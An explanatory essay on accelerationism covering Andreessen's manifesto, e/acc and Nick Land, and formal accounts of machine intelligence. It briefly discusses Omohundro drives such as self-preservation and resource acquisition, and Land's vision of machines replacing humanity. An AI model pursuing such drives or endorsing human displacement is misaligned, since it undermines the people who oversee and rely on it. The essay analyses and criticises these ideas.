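# AI as a "universal problem solver" and the accelerationist case for maximising intelligence

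## The argument and its three versions

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and capitalist development. The variety that spread through Silicon Valley in the early 2020s favours free markets and puts artificial intelligence (AI) at the centre. Its supporters think that AI can solve problems of every kind, that intelligence and energy each help produce more of the other, and that society should therefore increase both as fast as it can.

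The best-known statement of the case is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023 by Marc Andreessen, who helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The manifesto is a series of short declarations, most of which begin with "We believe". Andreessen identifies three sources of economic growth: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because rich societies are losing population and natural resources are limited. He also claims that more technology can solve any material problem, citing the Green Revolution as a response to starvation and vaccines as a response to pandemics.

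Andreessen then presents AI as the most general technology, "best thought of as a universal problem solver". His main example is medicine, where human and machine intelligence could work together on new cures, but his list of preventable deaths also includes car crashes and wartime friendly fire. He gives energy equal importance. He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of the rich countries, then multiply the rich countries' use by a thousand, then multiply everyone else's by the same amount, with nuclear fission now and fusion later. He argues that society should put intelligence and energy into a positive feedback loop, a process whose output increases its own input, and "drive them both to infinity".

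The benefit to people is abundance, which Andreessen measures by falling prices. If intelligence and energy both became too cheap to meter, all physical goods would be about as cheap as pencils are now. The world could then support 50 billion people or more, and those people would have more ideas, which would create more abundance.

### The argument in five steps

Andreessen does not arrange these beliefs as an argument, and a reader could accept some of them and drop the rest. Put in order, they come to this:

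1. Intelligence can solve problems of every kind.
2. Intelligence and energy increase each other.
3. Markets are the best engine of that increase.
4. More intelligence is good.
5. Therefore people should accelerate AI, and delaying it is a grave wrong.

"Intelligence" here means the ability to achieve goals across many environments. Premise 1 has a narrow and a broad version. When Andreessen discusses technology in general, his claim covers only material problems. He later writes that material abundance makes room for religion, politics and choices about how to live, which suggests that people will still settle those matters for themselves. The broad version, implied by the word "universal", extends well beyond material problems.

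Premise 2 gives intelligence and energy different roles, which Andreessen describes as "ideas, and the power to make them real". Better ideas lead to better power stations, and more power runs more of the machines that produce ideas. Andreessen writes that society *should* place intelligence and energy in a loop, so the premise is partly a description and partly a plan.

Premise 3 draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among buyers and sellers, and that no central planner can collect it. Prices combine that knowledge, which is why Andreessen calls the market itself "a form of intelligence". Technology and markets together make up the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to the British philosopher Nick Land. As evidence that the machine's output reaches ordinary people, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding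 that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, and the rest goes to everyone else.

Andreessen does little more than assert premise 4. He says that intelligence "makes everything better" and that smart people and smart societies outdo less smart ones on nearly every measure. His conclusion is much stronger than a preference for speed, since he calls deaths that AI could have averted, had its development not been prevented, "a form of murder".

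### From "is" to "ought"

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about how the world works, and someone could believe all three without wanting to speed anything up. Step 5 is a claim about what people should do, and a long-standing point in moral philosophy is that facts alone cannot establish such a claim. David Hume made this point in 1740, in a passage reprinted in Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*. Hume noticed that writers on morals shift from "is" to "ought" without remarking on the change. He could not see how anyone might deduce an "ought", which expresses a new relation, from statements that do not contain it.

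A doctor who knows that a drug shortens an illness by two days cannot conclude from that fact alone that the patient ought to take it. The doctor also needs a value judgement, for instance that a shorter illness is better for the patient and worth the side effects. In the accelerationist argument, premise 4 supplies this judgement. It is the only premise about value, so every claim in step 5 about what people ought to do depends on it.

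"More intelligence is good" can mean that intelligence is a final goal, which somebody wants for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, which somebody wants because it serves another. Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), a blog post about Land, gives the example of someone who wants to drive to Akron and so has to get a car. Getting the car is an instrumental goal, and being in Akron is the final one, unless the driver is going there for some further reason, such as a sister's wedding.

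How intelligence and final goals fit together is itself in dispute, and discussions usually refer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a chart with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point would be a possible mind. The stock example is a machine that understands chemistry, engineering and human psychology better than any person does and uses all of this to make as many paperclips as possible, with nothing in its intelligence obliging it to want something grander.

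The thesis concerns which minds are possible "in principle" and leaves open which ones engineers are likely to build. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, compares it to Hume's separation of reason from morality. The thesis is narrower, though, because it concerns only goals and doesn't use richer notions such as "ethics".

Land puts great weight on one qualification, that some instrumental goals serve almost any final goal. The paperclip machine cannot make paperclips if it is switched off or lacks metal and electricity, so staying on and acquiring both serve its goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described such instrumental goals as "basic AI drives", and other writers now call them Omohundro drives. They include self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources. Bostrom treats these drives as means to other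 goals, but Land denies that there are any other goals for them to serve.

### Three answers to what intelligence is for

In all three versions of the argument, accelerationists treat capitalism as a process that thinks, or at least learns, and oppose attempts to steer it from above. They disagree about premise 4.

Andreessen values intelligence for what it does for people. He writes in the manifesto that the techno-capital machine "serves us", and he insists that human beings are and will remain the masters of technology. The benefits he describes are longer lives, higher wages, cheaper goods and more freedom to choose how to live. He also borrows the economist Julian Simon's description of people as "the ultimate resource", which makes them a source of growth as well as its beneficiaries. In the terms used above, he treats intelligence as an enormously valuable instrumental goal and human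 flourishing as the final goal.

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, start instead from physics. They set out their position in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted on the newsletter of "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. The founders write that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and use it up, a process called dissipative adaptation, and they regard life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of that tendency. Their stated aim is to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that find and use ever more energy.

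E/acc does not reserve a place for human beings. It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon's wing of the movement calls itself post-humanist because it holds that intelligence must move into non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. The founders compare the human-centred view of intelligence with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. They do not value computing power alone, though. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning clever systems with no inner experience, because they expect conscious systems to win out, and they would not need to say this if consciousness did not matter to them. They also give more ordinary reasons for speed, such as their prediction that a civilisation that tries to stand still will fail. Their premise 4 therefore combines a cosmic direction with concern for the growth of civilisation, which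 makes it harder to classify as instrumental or final than in the other two versions.

Land's answer is the simplest and by far the hardest to accept. In *Meltdown* (1994), Land treats humanity as something for capital to overcome, "a problem, drag", and predicts that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." A later blog post, "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length, gives a theory of value to go with this prediction. In it Land claims that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes", and adds that nature has only ever produced final values through the overgrowth of instrumental ones. Pollack disagrees with Land's conclusion but finds this part plausible, because although loyalty and love may feel like ends in themselves, on a strictly naturalist view they took hold because they helped human genes to spread. If every end is an overgrown means, Land sees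 no reason to rank human ends above intelligence, the means that serves them all. Land calls taking the increase of intelligence as the goal "intelligence optimisation".

The three versions would judge differently a future, some centuries from now, in which machines far more intelligent than any person draw on the energy of many stars and no human beings are left. By Andreessen's standard the project would have failed completely, because there would be nobody for it to serve. Verdon's wing of e/acc could call it a success, so long as the machines were conscious and their civilisation was still growing. In Land's view, such a future need not lack anything of value.

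| | Andreessen | E/acc | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | The 2023 manifesto | The 2022 notes | *Meltdown* and the later blog posts |
| Why more intelligence is good | It makes people richer, healthier and freer | It follows the direction in which the universe already tends | It is the end itself |
| Kind of goal | Instrumental | Mixed | Final |
| Place of human beings | Masters and beneficiaries | One stage, with no special claim | Material that the process uses and leaves behind |
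| What is wrong with delay | People die who could have lived | It works against adaptation and invites decline | It is friction in a process that people do not control |

The last row affects step 5, "People should accelerate AI." This step suits Andreessen's manifesto, which is addressed to people who can choose, but it fits less easily with Land's view, in which human choice is hardly in control. In early 2026 the musician Grimes asked Land whether machines could be oriented toward human ends, and he replied with a forecast: "A.I. will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful." A New Yorker writer recorded the conversation in *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

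### Chronology

The ideas are older than the movement. Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of students, artists and theorists who used computing as a model for markets, genetics and much else. Land first delivered *Meltdown* as a talk at a Warwick conference in the spring of 1994. According to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, few in the audience knew what it was about. By 1998 Land had suffered a breakdown and left academia, and in the early 2000s reappeared in Shanghai as a journalist.

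Benjamin Noys, an academic critical of Land's view of capitalism, coined the word "accelerationism" for it later, in 2008. Leftists who hoped automation would bring about socialism adopted the word first, followed by neo-Nazis who hoped to cause social collapse through terrorism, so it still causes confusion when used without a qualifier.

In the 2010s Land wrote mainly online. His long 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" gave its name to an anti-democratic current on the internet right, and he published the posts against orthogonality on the blog *Xenosystems*. The blog disappeared in 2022, according to the Wikipedia article *Nick Land*. In the same year, e/acc took shape. Its earliest known document is a May newsletter by four pseudonymous writers, and the notes on principles and tenets followed in July. In those notes, the founders credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of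 intelligence.

Andreessen's manifesto came out fifteen months after the notes and closes with a list of "patron saints". The list includes Land and two of the e/acc founders, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, alongside Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace. Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind @BasedBeffJezos that December.

Land gained wider attention only in late 2025. In October the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and a guest, the occult researcher Conrad Flynn, spent close to half an hour discussing Land's ideas about AI. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* credits the episode with spreading those ideas far beyond their old audience. The art magazine Spike ran a piece titled *Nick Land November*. Vincent Lê's *Unknown Lands*, which the Melbourne newsletter The Paris End calls the first book-length appraisal of Land's thought, also dates from 2025, though Lê had written most of it in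 2017 and 2018. In February 2026 Land spoke to about a hundred people at a mansion in San Francisco, his first public appearance in the United States in a decade. Many of the young people who gathered around him afterwards mentioned jobs at AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Lê's essay *The no-human future*, published that June, contrasts Land's darker vision with the way terrorists and technology entrepreneurs have used accelerationism as a revolutionary weapon.

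## Nick Land's account of capitalism as a self-building intelligence

Land claims that capitalism is literally an artificial intelligence. In his view, computers are a late part of a process that began in Renaissance Europe, when trade and machinery started to feed each other's growth. This process has been getting better at calculating and building things ever since. People work for it and buy from it but do not direct it, and Land does not expect it to need them forever. This is the idea behind the word "techno-capital".

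Land's essays of the 1990s mix French philosophy with cybernetics and science fiction, and he rarely states his premises in them. They do contain an argument, though, and he later filled in much of the economics.

### From social codes to runaway growth

Land's account starts from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They thought that earlier societies held people and things in place with codes of kinship, custom and religion, which settled who worked for whom, who could marry whom and which goods could change hands. In their view, capitalism dissolves these codes and replaces them with prices and contracts. Drawing on Marx, they argued that capitalism began when two products of that dissolution met: workers who had nothing left to sell but their labour, and money that could buy anything, including labour. They called this loosening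 "deterritorialization", and also described a movement back, "reterritorialization", in which states, nations and families return.

In a much-quoted passage, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or push further into it, and they lean towards pushing further, to "accelerate the process". Land has built on that passage for more than thirty years but largely dismisses the movement back, which they call reterritorialization. When Lê brought it up in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land answered that Deleuze and Guattari have "absolutely zero authority" for him. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian journal article, objects that Land reads the pair selectively and dismisses their later warnings that deterritorialization can do damage. Land need not accept the whole theory, but the part he leaves out would explain why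 nation states and families still exist.

Land takes his mechanism from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. A thermostat works by negative feedback. When a room gets too warm, it turns the heating down, so the temperature stays near one point. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land identifies negative feedback with holding things in place and positive feedback with deterritorialization. He thinks a positive feedback loop between commerce and industry drives modern history. A bigger market makes it worth building better machines, which make goods cheaper, and cheaper goods make the market bigger.

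Engineers usually regard positive feedback as a fault, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls louder and louder until the equipment reaches its limit. Land answers this objection in "Circuitries" (1992), an essay in *Fanged Noumena*, the collection of his writings from 1987 to 2007. He distinguishes short-range runaway, which only gets bigger and soon exhausts itself, from long-range runaway, which alters its own design as it grows, so that whatever survives is "perpetuated as something redesigned". Evolving life is an easy example of the second kind, and Land thinks capitalism is another. In "Teleoplexy" (2014), an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*, he admits that explosions can last only in "the most radically anomalous cases", so much of his argument depends on capitalism being one of them.

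### Prices, profits and reversed ends

For a loop that grows and redesigns itself to count as an intelligence, Land also needs markets to process information. He draws this idea from the Austrian school of economics, especially Hayek. When frost kills a coffee crop, the price of coffee rises, some drinkers switch to tea and growers elsewhere plant more, although hardly any of them have heard about the frost. Land considers this a kind of thinking that doesn't happen in any one person's mind. Share prices extend it to the future, because investors pay today for profits they expect in ten years' time. In "Teleoplexy" he describes financial markets as the means by which capital values itself. He expects the price system to direct money into automation and self-improvement until the system becomes "technological hyper-cognition".

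Land sees the same pattern in software. In "Meltdown" he already preferred neural networks, which learn from examples, to the rule-based programs of the time. He told Compact in late 2025 that large language models had confirmed this view, since developers train them without being able to program them and no one knows what is going on inside them.

Not every Austrian economist would accept that the market is a mind. As Lê points out, Ludwig von Mises agreed that market order emerges without a plan, but he always traced it to the conscious decisions of individuals and rejected the idea of the market as an autonomous machine.

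Land's account also depends on reinvested profit. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, another Austrian, observed that people can often produce more by taking a roundabout route. Somebody who stops fishing for a week to make a net goes hungry at first but catches more fish afterwards. Land uses "acceleration" to mean the repeated diversion of resources from consumption into better tools. Lê adds that nobody stops because a producer who spends the profits on a comfortable life loses out to one who spends them on better equipment. Prices then show which equipment was better. Land replied that he would "triple underline" a huge amount of this.

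In Land's account, capitalism's means start to become its ends. "Means of production become the ends of production", he writes in "Teleoplexy", a title he coined for purposes that have turned back on themselves in this way. Most people would say that a society has factories to produce goods, and goods so that its members can live well. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* explains Land's 2013 blog post "Monkey Business" with a similar case: people eat to stay alive, and by the same reasoning capitalism exists to relieve hunger and leave people freer. On this view, production for its own sake is a "means-end-reversal", a mistake that somebody ought to correct. Land agrees that capitalism reverses means and ends but rejects the complaint, and he calls the human priorities that get left behind "monkey business".

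Land conflates two claims here. The first is that competition can force every firm to behave as if growth were the goal, which is plausible and requires no new theory of mind. The second is that growth has become the goal of the whole system. This is a much bigger claim, and Land's own complaints count against it. He told Lê that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the eggs on other projects instead of reinvesting them. If he is right, a large part of production still serves ends that people chose.

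### One turn of the cycle

The AI chip industry shows how these steps fit together. A company designs AI chips and sells them to firms that run data centres. If it handed all its profit to shareholders, a rival that put more money into its next design would soon take its customers, so it hires more engineers and buys more computers. The engineers simulate the next chip on machines that contain the current one. The new chip does more calculations per dollar, which lets AI companies train better models, and some of those models help the engineers write software and lay out circuits. Businesses whose competitors use the models feel they have to buy them too. More money comes back to the chip company, which starts the next round with better chips and models. Investors also value the company partly on chips that nobody has designed yet, which makes it cheaper to raise the money to design them.

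An engineer wants a salary, an investor wants a return and a customer wants help with a spreadsheet. None of them has to want more intelligence, but they produce it anyway, and others will quickly replace anyone who drops out. In this sense, Land calls mankind the "temporary host" of the process and not its master. Some people even work towards their own removal. The New Yorker's February 2026 profile, *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, gives an example from Numerai, a hedge fund that uses AI to make its trades. Numerai's founder said Land was especially taken with the chief data officer, who was trying as hard as he could to replace himself with AI.

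In late 2025, an article in Spike applied "Meltdown" to this industry and found Land's phrase "machine runaway" an accurate description of a US economy in which money pours into AI companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. The same article calls that economy a house of cards, which is a rather different diagnosis. If the money for chips comes mostly from investors who expect growth, and not from customers who find the models worth paying for, the loop can grow for years and then collapse. In Land's terms that would be short-range runaway, and the growth rate alone is not enough to identify which kind of runaway is happening.

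Even a loop that lasts might not be intelligent. A forest fire feeds itself by drying out the trees ahead of it, but it isn't intelligent. Unlike fires, markets try many methods and keep the ones that work. But natural selection does that too, and it produced eyes and wings without understanding or wanting anything. The chip cycle is good evidence that capitalism adapts and can move in a direction none of its participants picked.

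Land describes capitalism as an intelligence by redefining the word, which no longer means the ability to achieve goals. In "Teleoplexy" he calls the self-intensification of capital "indistinguishable from intelligence" and links it with complexity, connectivity and efficiency, all of which he thinks markets select for. This makes capitalism intelligent more or less by definition, but it doesn't show that capitalism has plans. Land concedes that accelerationists will eventually have to measure intelligence in this sense, though he offers no unit for it.

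### The invasion from the future

In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land writes that what looks to people like capitalism's past is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, which has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. The image draws partly on the *Terminator* films, in which a future machine sends agents back in time to secure its existence. D'Ancona reads the line as a claim about "retro-causality", meaning that later events cause earlier ones.

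Much of what Land says about the future requires only causes that already exist. The chip company's share price depends on what investors now expect of chips that do not yet exist. "Teleoplexy" extends the point to capital in general, where values that exist so far only as estimates acquire "a power of command" over economic life. Fiction can work in a similar way. Land calls fictions that make themselves real "hyperstition". A simple case would be an engineer who builds a machine after reading about it in a novel, which, like the investors' forecast, already exists when it has its effect.

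Land means more than this, though. "Machinic Desire" denies that ordinary forward causation can account for the process, and he has become more literal with age. In October 2025, Sobchak asked him about the "lemurs", spirit-like beings from his group's 1990s writings (*In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*). Land answered that they are "not metaphors", and accepted "time-traveling AIs from the future" as roughly the right description. He told Lê that capitalism has already taken the future and is flowing back to the present.

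The economic argument does not require a future machine to act on the present, but Land's confidence in the outcome does. If the machine really does act on the present, its arrival is settled. A forecast of the machine can also affect the present, but it may be wrong, and investors have paid for plenty of railways and websites that never made money. Land occasionally allows for failure. In "Teleoplexy" he thinks it conceivable that a state or some other large institution could abort the process, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI". Talking to Lê, he compared the difficulty to Calvinist predestination, under which believers have to act as though the future were open while holding that God has already decided it. He called that problem "notoriously unresolved".

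Land's dated forecasts have a mixed record. "Meltdown" lists thresholds through which he thought culture was accelerating: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, so the series converges on 2012, but no meltdown happened that year. In 1995, according to Compact, he told a Guardian journalist that the signs pointed to "a really big upheaval" in 1996. His 1992 guess in "Circuitries", that AI might need a few decades to overtake biological intelligence, looks much better today than the other forecasts.

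### What Andreessen and e/acc borrowed

Andreessen took from Land the self-reinforcing loop, the idea of the market as a form of intelligence and the phrase "techno-capital machine". But he added that people should propel the process, and his manifesto calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" so that the upward spiral never ends. Land thinks nobody can propel it. He told Sobchak, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it", and said in the same interview that acceleration "isn't progress" but a kind of entropy with speed attached.

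More importantly, Andreessen thinks the machine works for people, while Land thinks it uses them only for a while. In "Machinic Desire", Land models this on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory of the origin of life. DNA seems too complicated to have appeared without evolution, but evolution needs something that already copies itself. Cairns-Smith suggested that the first things to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his theory, carbon molecules formed on the crystals and at first depended on them completely, but gradually took over the copying until life went on without the clay. Land quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought a similar change was under way between humans and their machines.

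Andreessen keeps Land's mechanism but drops his conclusion, chiefly because prices have fallen and Nordhaus found that innovators keep little of the gains for themselves. This is real evidence that ordinary people have benefited. But it comes from a period in which every firm needed human workers and customers, and Land's claim is about what happens once firms need neither, so past benefits cannot settle whether he is right.

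Andreessen could give a better answer by appealing to ownership. If people own the machines, they can spend the profits even when nobody has to work. Land anticipated this argument in 1993, when he wrote that human ownership of capital was becoming as empty as democratic sovereignty. He asserts this more than he argues for it. Shareholders still collect dividends, and courts still enforce their claims. Who benefits from the loop depends on property law, taxes, wages and whatever else directs its output towards people, not on the loop itself. Most of these are negative feedback in Land's terms, but Andreessen needs at least some of them to keep working. That is awkward for a movement that treats attempts to steer capitalism as the main obstacle.

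The e/acc founders adopted Land's mechanism and more of his conclusion, since they don't promise humans a permanent place in the future. They differ from him mainly in basing their argument on thermodynamics and in being cheerful about the outcome.

### How much influence Land has

Conrad Flynn, Tucker Carlson's guest in October 2025, said that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley" and that occult convictions drove the AI boom more than profit did. When Compact asked Land about his influence about a week later, he said that he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone there. He also thought that Flynn and Carlson had the direction wrong in tracing the industry's ideas to him, saying, "That stuff is coming back to us." On his theory, the process from the future is responsible for both his essays and the AI companies.

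The New Yorker article *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* reports that Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher" and that, according to people in the industry, more and more reading groups are taking up his work. Richard Craib, the founder of Numerai, flew Land to San Francisco, and David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, hosted a party. Elon Musk posted afterwards that he had "unfortunately missed" it. Land spent that week meeting people in technology and said that everyone seemed to be doing amazing things.

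So powerful people read Land and like having him around, but nothing here shows that any of them built something, or decided against building it, because of him. Similar ideas also reached the industry by other routes. In a 1994 BBC documentary, Land said that flat networks were replacing command from the top, and Compact notes that better-known guests on the same programme said much the same thing. Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of Wired, wrote a book on bottom-up systems around that time. Verso Books' *On Nick Land* counts Land among the writers who act as antennae for the culture around them, which fits the evidence better than Flynn's story does. Even the young AI workers who crowded round him in San Francisco were looking for guidance more than acting on it, and the New Yorker's reporter was struck by how unsure they seemed of the world they were building.

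### Noys and the left accelerationists

Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" as a criticism. As Alex Williams explains in e-flux's *Escape Velocities*, Noys's definition also covers French thinkers of the 1970s, among them Deleuze and Guattari, who had concluded that if capitalism produces the forces that dissolve it, radicals should want more capitalism. Noys called this a politics of "the worse the better". Such a politics asks people to welcome damage now for the sake of a liberation that may never come. Mackay and Avanessian, who are much friendlier to accelerationism, acknowledge this danger and add another, that a supposedly radical enthusiasm for markets may be indistinguishable from giving in to them.

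Land can dismiss the first charge because he is not waiting for human liberation. He sees no difference between intensifying capitalism and destroying it. The second charge is harder for him to avoid, because he says the only agency left to people is to cooperate with this process.

Williams and Nick Srnicek turned Noys's insult into a programme with their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" (2013), which founded left accelerationism. They wanted to keep the technology and global scale of modern capitalism but use them for purposes other than profit. They argued that Land had confused speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves fast but only within its own rules, whereas real acceleration would mean exploring possibilities that go untried in the market. In *Escape Velocities* Williams added that the capitalism Land admired had "run dry" and was producing slightly better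 gadgets amid political and cultural stagnation.

The remark about gadgets has dated badly. According to the New Yorker, the AI build-out made up almost 40 per cent of US economic growth as of 2025. The objection about direction does not depend on that remark, because a process can speed up enormously and still move only towards what somebody will pay for.

Land replied in 2017 that Srnicek and Williams had drawn a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He defines capital as whatever accelerates society, so anything that did this consistently would count as capital, and an anti-capitalist accelerationism is impossible. This argument is too easy. If a network of state laboratories sped up technology for fifty years, Land would have to call it capital, and we could then infer nothing about markets, profit or private ownership from his claim. The argument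 also fits poorly with "Teleoplexy", where he had granted that left accelerationists might use a state to disrupt the process. He was more convincing when he observed that left accelerationism had, by 2017, mostly turned back into ordinary socialist politics.

### Race, neoreaction and the argument about intelligence

Land began on the far left. His essay "Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest", from the late 1980s, attacks nationalism, racism and patriarchy, and looks to militant feminism to bring them down. By the 2010s he was a leading figure in neoreaction, a movement of bloggers who reject democracy. He took up the ideas of the programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wanted to run states as companies. Both men use "the Cathedral" to mean the universities, media and officials who in their view hold the real power. The New Yorker describes Land's aim in this period as authoritarian city-states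 ruled by computers.

In these circles "intelligence" can refer to more than AI. Lyddon observes in *notes towards an accelerationist theology* that the word has also come to imply theories of racial difference in IQ, which their supporters call "human biodiversity". Land wrote sympathetically about such theories in the 2010s. He described himself to Sobchak as a "demographic-reconstruction alarmist", meaning that he thinks liberal societies can absorb immigrants only within limits. According to Lê, Land thinks certain populations, such as Protestant ones, are more favourable to modern capitalism than others.

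None of the steps from feedback to reversed ends refers to race or requires a particular form of government, so a reader can reject Land's racial theories without changing his account of the loop. Land had most of these steps in place by 1993, well before neoreaction existed, and Tuomas finds no fundamental break in his philosophy between the two periods. The influence runs mostly from his theory of capital to his politics. In the 1990s Land wrote that a "human security system" was holding runaway capitalism back. He later gave that role to the Cathedral, and anyone who already thinks of politics as a brake on intelligence will see democracy as another brake.

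However, his forecast relies on the politics. He told Lê that libertarians have never explained how capital is supposed to defend itself against governments. He values Yarvin's idea of "sovereign property", which needs no higher authority to protect it, because it addresses this gap. He also said that the Chinese were once "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening", and that it took a century of humiliation to let it loose there. If a civilisation could hold capitalism back for that long, and if capital still needs the right kind of state to protect it, people have had far more control over it than "temporary host" suggests.

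## Whether intelligence can solve any problem

Land's "intelligence" is a property of capitalism as a whole and has no unit of measurement. Andreessen's description of AI as a universal problem solver depends on a more ordinary sense of the word, in which one machine can be better than another at achieving goals. Computer scientists were working on that idea decades before either man wrote about it.

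In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began a program they called the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon explained its method with the example of a parent taking a child to nursery school. The child is at home and should be at school, so the difference to remove is distance. A car removes distance, but the parent's car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent has to contact the shop. The program likewise compared the present situation with the goal, chose an action that would reduce the difference, and treated anything that blocked the action as a smaller problem to solve first.

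The program could prove simple theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and by 1969 George Ernst and Newell had run it on eleven kinds of task. But it could not start a task until a person had written out the possible situations, the permitted actions and which differences from the goal each action reduced. Writing this out was often most of the work. Bigger problems also had far too many sequences of actions to search.

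In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine without those limits. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed everyone at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". People who quote this line often drop his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

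Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and described its aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. This plan assumes that a single ability underlies success at very different problems. Legg had already tried to define that ability mathematically.

### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and identified their common feature as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then modelled this ability as an exchange between an agent and an environment. On each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the sight of the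 coins is the observation, and the player's winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

The intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

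- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The Σ in front adds up the results for all of them.
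- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will do.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

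Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and a weight of 1/8, and one with a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.4 in the complex one scores 0.1125. A specialist that gets nothing in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores about 0.031. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

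Legg and Hutter make the reward part of the environment, not the agent, so whoever sets up the environment also sets the goal. The organiser of the coin game could reward wrong guesses instead, and a capable player would learn to guess wrong. The formula does not measure whether a reward is worth having. Who should choose the goals is a separate question, which critics of accelerationism discuss at length.

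High intelligence in this sense doesn't guarantee success either. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will have settled on "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it had the best prospects given what the player knew. Even a perfect reasoner has to go and get the information it lacks about the world, or risk acting without it.

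### The perfect agent that nobody can build

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. Before each action, AIXI takes every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, works through all the possible futures, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI. To find the complexity of an environment, it would have to identify the shortest program that generates that environment, which means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs run for a very long time without finishing, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever stop.

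Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can compute AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, even by starting with a rough answer and improving it the longer it runs. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good. It wouldn't matter which one AIXI took, but finding out whether there is a tie is itself too hard. Leike and Hutter did find a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best and that a program can approach, although nobody can tell when the program has run for long enough.

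The impossibility of a perfect agent is a smaller problem for accelerationists than it looks, because an AI doesn't have to be perfect to cure a disease, just as a chess player doesn't have to be perfect to beat the world champion. But it does mean that no AI can be a "universal" problem solver in the literal sense. Turing's halting problem, for example, is well defined, but no machine can solve it in general, however intelligent it is.

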